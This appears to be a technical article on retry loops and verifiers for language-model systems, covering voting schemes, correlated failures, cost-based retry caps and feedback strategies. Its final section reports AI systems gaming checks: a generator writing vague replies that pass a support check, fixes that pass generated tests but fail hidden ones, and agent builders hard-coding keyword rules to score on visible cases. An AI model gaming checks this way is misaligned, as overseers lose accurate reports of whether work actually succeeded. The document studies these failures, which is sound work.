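| Method | Chains with every answer right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One step at a time, with the full history in each prompt | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One step at a time, with only the needed answer and a verifier | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

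The most accurate method differs from the full-history method in both its shorter prompts and its verifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verifier contributed. For many uses, the single call would be the sensible choice, because it got more than 90% of the chains right with far fewer input tokens.

### MAKER and voting until one answer leads by k

Even a very good verifier may not be accurate enough for a run of a million steps. For a 99% chance that the whole run is correct, no more than about one accepted step in 100 million can be wrong. If 99% of drafts are right, the verifier can accept only about one in every million wrong drafts.

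*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that reaches very low error rates without a separate model or test suite to judge correctness. MAKER divides the task into the smallest possible steps and gives the model only what it needs for the current one. The model answers each step several times, and each answer counts as a vote. MAKER stops sampling when one answer has k more votes than any other, and uses that answer as the input to the next step.

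Before counting a vote, MAKER discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format and asks the model again. These simple checks are useful because when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answer is often too long or breaks the format.

The formula for k follows from comparing pairs of vote sequences. Suppose that a vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins by k after w wrong votes, the sequence contains w + k right votes and has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the rival wins, with probability pʷ × (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing one by the other always gives (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Those are the odds that the right answer wins, so

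chance that one step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power m gives the chance that all m steps are right. For a target R, the required lead is

k ≥ ln(R^(−1/m) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

If p is 99%, a lead of four gives odds of 99⁴ to 1, or about 96 million to 1. Over a million steps:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of no errors in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | practically 0% |
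| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 98.96% |
| 5 | 99.99% |

Setting k = 4 gives about 99% success, although the formula rounds up to k = 5 for a target of exactly 99%. Like the attempt cap, k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

On average, each vote increases the right answer's lead by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A step therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, which is 4.1 in this example. If the system discards some answers, the number of calls is the number of votes divided by the share of answers it keeps. A perfect verifier would need only 1.01 drafts per step, each with one check, so it would use less compute than voting as long as a check used less than about three drafts do. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, any method that only samples answers at each step needs more samples per step as the task gets longer, while the number of attempts per step stays the same with a perfect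 verifier.

MAKER needs small steps because it counts answers as votes for the same result only if they match exactly. If each call had to produce 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step, almost every answer would contain an error, and matching answers would be extremely rare. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one step per call.

### A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi

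Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, included the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned one move and the resulting position.

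The team first measured error rates on a sample of steps and used the formula to predict the cost for several models. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest predicted cost among the proprietary models, although some others made fewer errors. In two runs on 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong in both, which suggested that voting would work. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gave k = 3.

The full run had no errors. The system settled most steps with the first three votes, but one step took 18. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model read one peg upside down and mistook its bottom disk for the top one. Two wrong answers made the same illegal move and differed only in where they listed the disk afterwards. Votes had to match exactly, so these counted as different answers. If the model had listed the disk in the same place each time, the wrong move would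 have been harder to outvote.

Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly with steps that began with two wrong votes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong about once in 1,000. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. But when the team kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, many more steps began with two wrong votes than would be expected if errors were independent. This is a reason for a retry loop to reject a malformed draft and request a new one instead of repairing it.

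The result shows that a small model can follow a known procedure for a million steps. The team supplied that procedure in every prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model could find it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle.

The formula also requires the right answer to be more common than its rival at every step. If p is 40%, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 1.7% of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most steps were easy, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. With one step per call and a required lead of three votes, it solved 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. GPT-5.2 solved 96%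 of runs with 16 pieces on each side but none with 15, so task length was not the main problem.

Pushkin and Abbé address this by having the model look ahead when its first votes disagree. The model predicts the next eight steps from the current position and from the previous one, and each prediction gives a vote on the current step. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few steps later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% with 12 pieces on each side, and from zero to 76% with 13.

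A retry loop with a good verifier can complete a step even when the right answer isn't the model's most common one. If the model is right 40% of the time and the verifier makes no mistakes, the loop needs 2.5 attempts on average.

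## When repeated attempts fail together

The formula for the retry cap assumes that every draft has the same chance of passing, whatever happened to earlier drafts. In practice, a generator answers some questions correctly nearly every time and gets others wrong nearly every time, perhaps because the policy document hardly covers them. Retries then help fewer customers than the formula predicts, and they can release more wrong answers.

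### The same averages with some hard requests

Suppose the shop's generator always fails on 5% of requests and is right 94.7% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 90%, and the verifier still accepts 95% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt per customer, the results are the same as before, so a test with one draft per request would not distinguish the two cases.

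The verifier now rejects 9.5% of drafts for an ordinary request and 90% of drafts for a hard one. After N attempts,

fallback rate = 0.95 × 0.095ᴺ + 0.05 × 0.9ᴺ

| Attempt cap | Right answer | Wrong answer | Fallback response | Fallback if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 0.25% |
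| 4 | 94.4% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| 38 | 94.4% | 5.5% | 0.09% | practically 0% |

With four attempts, about 100 times as many customers get the fallback response as the simple formula predicts, and twice as many get a wrong answer. Meeting the target of 0.1% fallbacks requires a cap of 38 attempts instead of four. For every 10,000 customers, raising the cap from four to 38 produces less than one additional right answer and about 320 additional wrong ones. The fallback rate falls almost entirely because the verifier eventually accepts a wrong draft for nearly every hard request.

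As in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, a higher cap changes only the mix of ordinary and hard requests among the released answers. At every cap, 0.6% of accepted answers to ordinary requests are wrong, as are all accepted answers to hard requests.

The rise in wrong answers also depends on how much the wrong drafts differ. The table assumes that each new wrong draft has its own 10% chance of passing. If the generator repeated the same wrong answer every time, and the verifier always gave it the same verdict, the verifier would accept it on the first attempt for one hard request in ten and always reject it for the other nine. Wrong answers would stay near 1% at any cap, but the fallback rate would never drop below 4.5%. Real systems probably fall between these two cases.

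### How each rejection changes the odds

A rejection is evidence that the request is hard. Before the first draft, the probability is 5%. Hard requests whose first draft fails make up 4.5% of all requests (0.05 × 0.9), and ordinary requests whose first draft fails make up 9% (0.95 × 0.095). After one rejection, the probability that the request is hard is therefore 4.5 / 13.5, or 33%. Repeating the calculation gives 83% after two rejections and 98% after three:

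| Attempt | Chance that the request is hard | Drafts that pass | Wrong answers among those that pass | Right answers released per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 86.5% | 1.2% | 85.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 63.7% | 5.8% | 16.3 |
| 3 | 83% | 24.0% | 35% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 98% | 11.7% | 83% | 0.2 |

Five out of six answers that pass on the fourth attempt are wrong, compared with only 1.2% of those that the same verifier passes on the first. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same tendency when human experts rechecked maths solutions that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts a problem had needed before the verifier's verdicts differed, the more often its accepted solutions were wrong. Language models that rechecked the same solutions underestimated these errors.

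The drop in the pass rate depends on how much requests differ. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, derives a formula for it. Let s be the pass rate on the current attempt and V the variance of the pass rate across the requests that reach it. Then

next pass rate = s − V / (1 − s)

For the shop's first attempt, V is 0.031, so the next pass rate is 0.865 − 0.031 / 0.135, or 63.7%. If all requests were equally hard, V would be zero and the pass rate would stay the same. Under these assumptions, the pass rate can never rise from one attempt to the next, but it could if the developer changed the prompt or the model between attempts.

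### Deriving a cap from costs

A target for the fallback rate alone can push the cap far too high, as the 38 attempts show. A better method is to put a price on a wrong answer. Let a right answer be worth 1, the fallback response 0, and a wrong answer −C. Another attempt is worthwhile if

chance of releasing a right answer > C × chance of releasing a wrong answer

After one rejection, the next attempt releases a right answer 60% of the time (0.667 × 0.90) and a wrong one 3.7% of the time (0.667 × 0.0053 + 0.333 × 0.10). A second attempt is therefore worth making if C, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is below about 16. This limit, given for each attempt in the last column of the table, falls to 1.9 for a third attempt and 0.2 for a fourth.

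A team that sets C at 5 should stop after two attempts, and one that sets it at 20 should stop after one. If C is above 85.5, even the first attempt does more harm than good. If all requests were equally hard, the limit on C would be 85.5 at every attempt, so the harm from wrong answers would never be a reason to stop retrying.

The fallback response often has some value. Suppose a member of staff answers the customer instead, and the shop values that at 0.8. Compared with the staff answer, a right answer from the assistant gains only 0.2, while a wrong one, valued at −5, loses 5.8. The loss is 29 times the gain, so the shop should allow one attempt and hand the customer over to staff if it fails.

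Computing costs can matter as well. In the mixed example, each additional right answer costs 1.7 drafts on the second attempt, 6.4 on the third and 51 on the fourth. Huang calculated such prices for a coding agent, OpenHands, which had attempted each of 500 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified four times:

| Attempt cap | Issues resolved | Average spending per issue | Price of each issue added by the last attempt |
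|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $10.14 |

If all the issues had been equally hard, four attempts would have resolved 97%. The average cost per resolved issue rose only from $0.70 to $1.32, but the last few resolved issues cost much more than the average. Someone who values a resolved issue at $5 should stop after two attempts. These figures do not include the cost of wrong acceptances, because Huang counts every issue that passes the tests as resolved.

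Once one attempt costs more than it is worth, later ones usually do too. There can be exceptions, for example if hard requests cost much less to attempt. It is then safer to calculate the total value at every cap and choose the cap with the highest value.

### Weak models and flawed tests

Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that a low retry cap can be best even when computing is free. They used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the older HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether an accepted program was correct. They used at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

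Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, then a leading model, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many times they retried.

The team then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrongly accepted one a penalty between 0 and 8. They simulated every cap up to 200 by shuffling the stored programs 1,000 times. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

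The cause was the same as in the shop's example. Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, and after a few attempts mostly hard ones remained. Stroebl and colleagues modeled this with figures measured for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 58% of the problems with probability 0.87 and the rest with probability 0.13. The tests accepted every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. In this model, the tests accept 5.1 right programs for every wrong one on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best cap is two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the model should not attempt the problems at all.

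The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the team could not explain the difference. The tests in these experiments never rejected a correct program. With a verifier that sometimes does, a second attempt would be more valuable than these results suggest.

Later work has confirmed the main result. Iyengar's finding that a stronger model's wrong programs pass the tests more often is compatible with the 2024 result, because the two studies describe different rates. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Of the accepted programs, 3% of the strong model's and 12% of the weak model's are wrong. The tests catch more of the weak model's wrong programs, but it writes so many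 more of them that they still make up a larger share of its accepted programs.

### How far retries fall short in practice

On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a right answer to 61% of the problems in ten tries each, instead of the predicted 96%. Some of the problems it almost never solved were still solvable with enough tries. In Iyengar's data, thousands of drafts per problem produced at least one right answer for 98% of the set. But a few more attempts at these hard problems would rarely help, and over thousands of attempts a fallible verifier would have many chances to accept a wrong draft before a right one appeared.

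*Fewer Bits, More Tries* reports how often none of a model's programs passed the available tests. These are the results for Coder-7B, next to what eight attempts would achieve if all the problems in a set were equally hard:

| Problem set | Fallback rate, 1 attempt | 8 attempts, predicted | 8 attempts, measured | 50 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 12.4% | under 0.01% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
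| MBPP+ | 18.2% | under 0.01% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| BigCodeBench | 40.1% | 0.07% | 20.8% | 13.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.8% | 13% | 55.4% | 38.9% |

Even the drop to 38.9% on LiveCodeBench is less useful than it looks. After 50 attempts, 61.1% of the problems had a program that passed the public examples, but the system's final choice was correct on only 33.7% of all problems. At least 27% of the problems therefore ended with a wrong program that had passed those examples, up from about 6% with a single attempt. On HumanEval+, that share stayed near 5%. In a separate run with 500 attempts per problem, the model still produced no correct program for 57% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

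Even an easy request can fail every time. Another model in that study, Qwen3.6-27B, often left out the markers that the test software used to find the program in an answer. Answers without them never passed, and on 93 of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems all 50 answers had formatting errors. When the format was right, 63% of the programs passed. Fixing the output format would probably have helped far more than another 50 attempts. The shop should likewise read some of the requests that use up every attempt, because the cause may be a missing page in the policy document or a verifier that always rejects one correct phrasing.

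Image-editing loops have the same problem. *RetryRoute* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open image-editing models, using an AI judge to accept or reject each edit. After a failure, the same model succeeded only 17–53% as often as on a first try. For FLUX.2 [klein], a small, fast model, the judge accepted 67% of first tries but only 15% of retries made right after a failure. On one benchmark, eight attempts produced an accepted edit for 80.4% of requests. Independent attempts would have brought this to almost 100%.

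Passes that followed a failure were also less trustworthy. The judge combined the scores of two models, and Cui and colleagues checked its decisions against one of the two alone. That model agreed with 84–93% of first-try passes but only 51–75% of later ones. The drop appeared in all eight groups of tests, although the model's agreement does not prove that an edit is good.

Drafts can differ in wording without being independent. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) had models write answers that met several requirements at once. Choosing the best of five drafts gave about two-fifths of the improvement that independent drafts would have given. Nearly all of the drafts were different texts, but they tended to break the same requirements.

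A low success rate on the first attempt does not show whether retries are worthwhile. Liu and colleagues gave models 32 attempts at arithmetic problems in 320 combinations of model, number base, operation and length. The model solved every problem at least once in 235 of these combinations and left some unsolved in the other 85. One model, R1-14B, got 14% of six-digit multiplications in base 7 right on the first attempt and solved 84% within 32. It would have solved 99% if every attempt at every problem had had the same 14% chance of success. In some other combinations, 32 attempts produced no right answers.

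Some tasks are hard for every model, so changing the generator would not remove all of these failures. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through 280 chains of 20 requests each. For 44 of the chains, no model succeeded on its first attempt, and 19 were still incomplete after every model had made eight attempts. Iyengar found 26 issues, of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved.

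### When many requests share one budget

Besides capping attempts per request, a system can limit attempts on hard requests by sharing one budget of attempts across a batch. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) describe such a method in *More Bang for the Buck*. It tries every problem once, then retries the unsolved ones in successive rounds. A problem with several failed attempts is probably hard, so the next attempt is better used on a problem with fewer failures.

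The new method has been proved to solve at least as many problems correctly, in expectation, as any other way of dividing independent attempts, as long as the verifier accepts right drafts more often than wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems in the first round. Retrying each problem until it was solved covered 34% with the same number of attempts. This comparison favours the new method, because a loop with a cap of two or three would also have avoided getting stuck on the hardest problems.

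The shop could use this method for overnight work, such as drafting replies to a backlog of emails. It suits live chat less well, because a customer whose first draft failed would have to wait while the system served everyone else.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

To find out how much requests differ, the shop has to draw several drafts for each of them. Two are enough to detect a difference. If V is the variance of the pass rate across requests, then

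share of requests with both drafts rejected = (1 − s)² + V

In the mixed example, the verifier rejects both drafts for 4.9% of requests. If the attempts were independent, it would reject both for 1.8%, so V is the difference, 0.031. This test needs no labels.

Two drafts cannot show whether a few requests are nearly hopeless or many are moderately difficult, and the right cap depends on which is true. A common way to describe a spread of pass rates is a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After n rejections, it predicts that the next draft will pass with probability

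α / (α + β + n)

A curve with the shop's average and variance has α = 2.41 and β = 0.38. It gives the correct success rate for the second attempt, 63.7%, but overestimates the third and fourth at 50% and 42% (the true rates are 24% and 12%). It therefore predicts a fallback rate of 1.4% with four attempts, when the true rate is 3.3%.

Meir and colleagues derive a relation that can reveal such a mismatch. If the beta curve fits, the ratio of requests unsolved before an attempt to requests solved by that attempt should rise by the same amount each time. If every accepted draft counts as solved, the shop's ratios are 1.2, 1.6, 4.2 and 8.5. The increases get much larger, which suggests a group of very hard requests.

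Iyengar's pilots typically use 8 to 64 labelled drafts per task. The method fits a beta curve and can add a separate group of tasks that the model never solves. Iyengar also tested a more flexible curve that can have a spike at zero. In forecasts of how many software issues a growing pool of agents would resolve, the plain beta curve was off by 3.8 percentage points on average and the flexible one by 2.2. The plain curve allowed for too few unsolvable issues.

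The shop could reasonably start by generating eight drafts for each of 300 recent requests. In the mixed example, the verifier would accept about seven of the eight drafts for an ordinary request and about one for a hard request. Counting requests with three or fewer accepted drafts as hard would classify more than 99% of each group correctly. About 15 of the 300 requests would be hard, so the estimate of their share would still be rough, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. Adding requests would narrow that interval more than adding drafts to the same requests.

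For requests that seldom pass, staff should label every accepted draft, which in this example means only about a dozen. They should also read some of the rejected drafts, because a verifier that rejects correct answers produces the same low pass counts as a generator that writes wrong ones. For easier requests, labeling a random sample of accepted drafts is enough to estimate the error rate.

The shop can then calculate the result of any cap up to eight without assuming a particular curve. Huang does this by averaging over every order in which the recorded attempts could have happened, stopping each sequence at the first success or at the cap. If x of a request's n drafts passed, the chance that a loop with cap N would have ended in the fallback response is

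C(n − x, N) / C(n, N)

If two of a request's eight drafts pass the verifier and the cap is two, the chance that both attempts fail is 15/28, or 54%. If one of the two passing drafts is wrong, the remaining 46% splits equally between a right answer and a wrong one. The shop can average over all requests to get the rates of right answers, wrong answers and fallbacks at each cap, then use the cost rule to choose the best cap. For caps above eight, it would need more drafts per request or a fitted curve.

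Such a pilot is better at comparing options than at predicting exact results. In Iyengar's forecasts on MATH with a simulated verifier, the largest error among the available options averaged 11 percentage points, but the option chosen from these forecasts was only 0.5 points worse than the best one. Most of the error came from differences between the pilot problems and the later ones, which affected all the options alike. When Iyengar's planner treated errors as independent, this gap from the best option rose to 1.7 points.

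A shop whose loop is already running can estimate the pass rate at each attempt from its logs. Cui and colleagues count how many requests reached a given number of failures, n, and how many of those passed on the next attempt, k. They estimate the chance of passing as

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

which avoids estimates of exactly 0% or 100% when few requests have got that far. In the mixed example, 1,000 customers would produce 135 second attempts, 49 third attempts and 37 fourth attempts. That is enough to show the pass rate falling from 86.5% to around 12%, but the logs alone cannot show that most of the answers accepted on the fourth attempt are wrong.

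## What to change between attempts

After a rejection, the loop can resend the same prompt or first change something, by adding the reason for the rejection, retrieving more material, switching to another model, or redoing only the faulty passage. In the earlier example, resending the same prompt never produces a right answer to the hard requests. A change might, but some changes make the next draft worse than a plain retry would.

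### Plain retries and retries with feedback

A plain retry requires one more draft and one more check. It can fix only errors that the model makes some of the time, and it needs random sampling. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that small programming models set to always take the most likely token returned exactly the same failed program on every retry.

Verma therefore sampled the retries at temperature 0.8 and compared four kinds of retry on 378 problems from MBPP+. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with up to eight retries per problem:

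| What the retry prompt adds | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No retry) | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Feedback seems to help the smallest model by 12 points compared with no retry, but plain retries help it by 18. The test output was never measurably better than the bare notice, even though it came from the same tests that decided the score. Asking for a diagnosis took 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as a plain retry.

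The models tended to copy the failed program when it was in the prompt. In that condition, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% for plain retries. Adding solved examples from other problems had no measurable effect, so prompt length doesn't explain the harm. The harm was greatest for weak models, probably because their first attempts were worse starting points.

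Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested the failed draft and the error message separately. Two models had to prove theorems in Lean that they had already failed to prove once, with four new attempts at each:

| What the retry prompt adds | Qwen3.6-27B, solved out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
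| That instruction and a notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Both, plus the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Both, plus the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Both, plus the error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| Both, plus a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

For Qwen, the error message roughly made up for the harm done by the failed proof. Most of that recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof used syntax from an older version of Lean. On those, the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. Feedback can therefore help when it identifies a specific error. When the prompt left out the failed proof, error messages from unrelated problems worked about as well as the right ones.

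Feedback also makes prompts longer. In a second experiment of up to 64 attempts, each prompt included earlier proofs and their errors. Qwen's prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a plain retry. Qwen solved 44.5% of runs with feedback and 62.8% without, but with only 11 problems, that gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover solved 24.5% with feedback and 75.3% without, a gap too large to be due to chance.

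Some comparisons do not favour plain retries. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a study in numerical mathematics, a verifier accepted 20 of 42 revised proposals and 25 of 55 fresh ones, which is no real difference. *ReAPO* (2026) trained a small model to use the verifier's feedback. Fresh samples still did slightly better with very few attempts, but with large budgets, allowing one retry with feedback after each failure matched the success rate of 2,048 fresh samples with about 1.7 times fewer responses. A cap of two to four attempts is at the low end of that range.

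In Rajpal's help-centre example, the next prompt contains the failed answer. These results suggest leaving that answer out and adding only facts that the generator lacked, such as "the limit for opened items is 14 days". But the results come from programs and proofs and may not apply to customer service replies, so the shop should compare both versions on its own requests.

### When the model checks its own answers

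The reason for a rejection is only useful if the rejection is right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, tested GPT-4 as both generator and verifier. They used 100 problems from each of four domains:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
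- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- Blocksworld: plan the moves that rearrange a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same planning task with misleading names for the actions and objects.

In the self-checking condition, GPT-4 answered and then judged its own answer. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with all the earlier answers and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, an exact program checked each answer and, depending on the condition, reported that it was wrong, named the first error or listed every error. In the last condition, the system repeated the original prompt until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

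| | One answer | Self-check | Exact check, "wrong" only | Exact check, first error | Exact check, all errors | Exact check, same prompt, 15 tries | Exact check, same prompt, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

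Self-checking made the results worse in three of the four domains, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. The loop had no fallback response, so when the rounds ran out, the last answer counted, even if GPT-4 had rejected a correct one earlier. GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so an accepted colouring was less likely to be correct than an unchecked one. When it criticised colourings, it also often cited connections that did not exist.

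The exact checker helped in every domain, but the detail of its feedback mattered only in Blocksworld. There, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 plain retries. In the other domains, 25 plain retries did better than 15 rounds with any kind of feedback. Plain retries can also use fewer tokens, because a prompt that keeps the whole history grows with every round.

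Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues later got much better results from self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the conditions for each action and had it check a plan one action at a time, working out the new state after each. Accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without an external checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. Self-checking had already helped GPT-4 in this domain, so the result doesn't contradict the failures elsewhere.

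Both studies used older models, and their error rates won't carry over to current ones. A developer who wants a model to check its own answers should still give it explicit rules to apply step by step, and measure how many correct answers it rejects. Even then, the model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

### More material or another model

If the supplied material doesn't contain the answer, more drafts will not help. For example, if the shop's search found the returns page but the customer asked about the guarantee, the loop should search again with different terms before the next attempt. This adds a search and lengthens the prompt for both models. The verifier must receive the new page too, or it will reject answers that the page supports. Verma's solved examples show the risk of adding material just because it looks similar.

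Switching to another model can help when the first one has a particular weakness. It adds the second model's fees and requires measuring the verifier's error rates on that model's drafts. But some requests are hard for every model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, restarted agents from 12 failed tasks and had them retry, verify the current result or hand over to a replacement agent. Even the options that had done best in earlier trials succeeded in only 1.4–8.3% of new runs. More than half of the episodes failed because the model broke the rules of the test setup, so the study provides little evidence about which option is best.

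### Redoing only part of a draft

Keeping the good part of a draft saves tokens, but the kept text can lead the model to repeat the error. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In a test on 77 small Sudoku puzzles that a model had got wrong, blanking exactly the wrong cells and having the model refill them fixed only 6 puzzles, because the surrounding text still supported the wrong digits. Blanking part of the earlier reasoning as well fixed 13.

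Their own method redoes larger passages. A trained verifier scores the text after each block of 32 tokens. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives for the whole block, and the system keeps the highest-scoring of the five versions, counting the original. It does this at most three times per problem. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 35.3% to 43.4%, using 1.9 to 3.5 times the compute of a single draft. Writing four complete drafts and picking the best reached 44.9%, using about four times the compute. On GSM8K, 114 of the 154 corrected answers had their first replacement in the opening block, so errors near the start matter most.

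Models that write from left to right can backtrack in a similar way. In theory, the saving can be enormous. Suppose only one string of 20 symbols is acceptable, and the generator picks each symbol correctly half the time. Checking only complete strings would take about 21 million symbols on average, while a perfect check after every symbol would take 40. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove this and test a practical version with a learned checker:

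1. The generator adds one token.
2. The checker estimates whether the text so far can still lead to a valid result.
3. If the checker rejects it, the system deletes the last few tokens and replaces them with the ones the generator considers most likely.
4. Generation continues, with a limit on the number of backtracks.

One test used strings of brackets that have to match. At points where the model had previously made an error, it completed 33% of strings correctly without backtracking and 92% with up to four backtracks of six tokens each. Going back further helped, which fits the Sudoku result.

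The gain was smaller on a more realistic task, in which CodeLlama wrote test cases for a simple function. The share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a checker that gave random scores, the share was 66.3%. The full gain depended on backtracking only when the checker's score was below 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the share was 67.6%, probably because the system used up its four backtracks on text that was fine. Once the backtracks run out, the generator finishes without further checks, so the complete draft still needs a verifier.

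*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of attempts at each step in a chain of reasoning. The generator proposes a step, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether it is likely to lead to a right answer. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five chains this way and takes a majority vote on the answer.

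A setting controls how strict the system is. A proposal with a combined score of 0.9 passes 90% of the time at the most lenient setting tested and 35% of the time at the most accurate one. The system used up all five proposals on 46% of steps at the lenient setting and on 67% at the accurate one. Nearly half of the steps at the lenient setting were therefore ones the system had first rejected, though Fadeeva and colleagues call the 46% "relatively infrequent". The rates were much lower on MATH, at 11% and 20%, because the verifier's training data came from similar problems.

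Even so, the method's accurate setting answered 63.1% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for a verifier-weighted vote over 25 unguided chains that used a similar number of tokens. But the method always gives an answer, however many steps the system rejected. A shop that used it would need a final check that can reject the whole answer.

### Feedback that teaches the generator to pass the check

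Suppose the verifier reports that the return policy doesn't support "30 days". On the next attempt, the generator may reply, "You can return items within the period stated in our policy." This passes the support check but doesn't help the customer.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often software fixes that pass generated tests fail hidden ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both fixes and tests for 449 reported bugs. The first fix passed the generated tests for 229 bugs, but 22% of those fixes failed the hidden tests. For the other 220 bugs, the model revised the fix or the test for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more passes, 14 of which (64%) failed the hidden tests. The problem remained when the model could not see the generated test and received little more than a pass or fail, as 8 of the 14 resulting passes failed the hidden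 tests.

Part of the increase would have happened without feedback, because the bugs that reached the revision stage were harder. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, provides more direct evidence. One agent scored 100 on the cases its builder could see and 28.3 on held-out cases. Some builders had written rules that used keywords to recognise the visible types of task.

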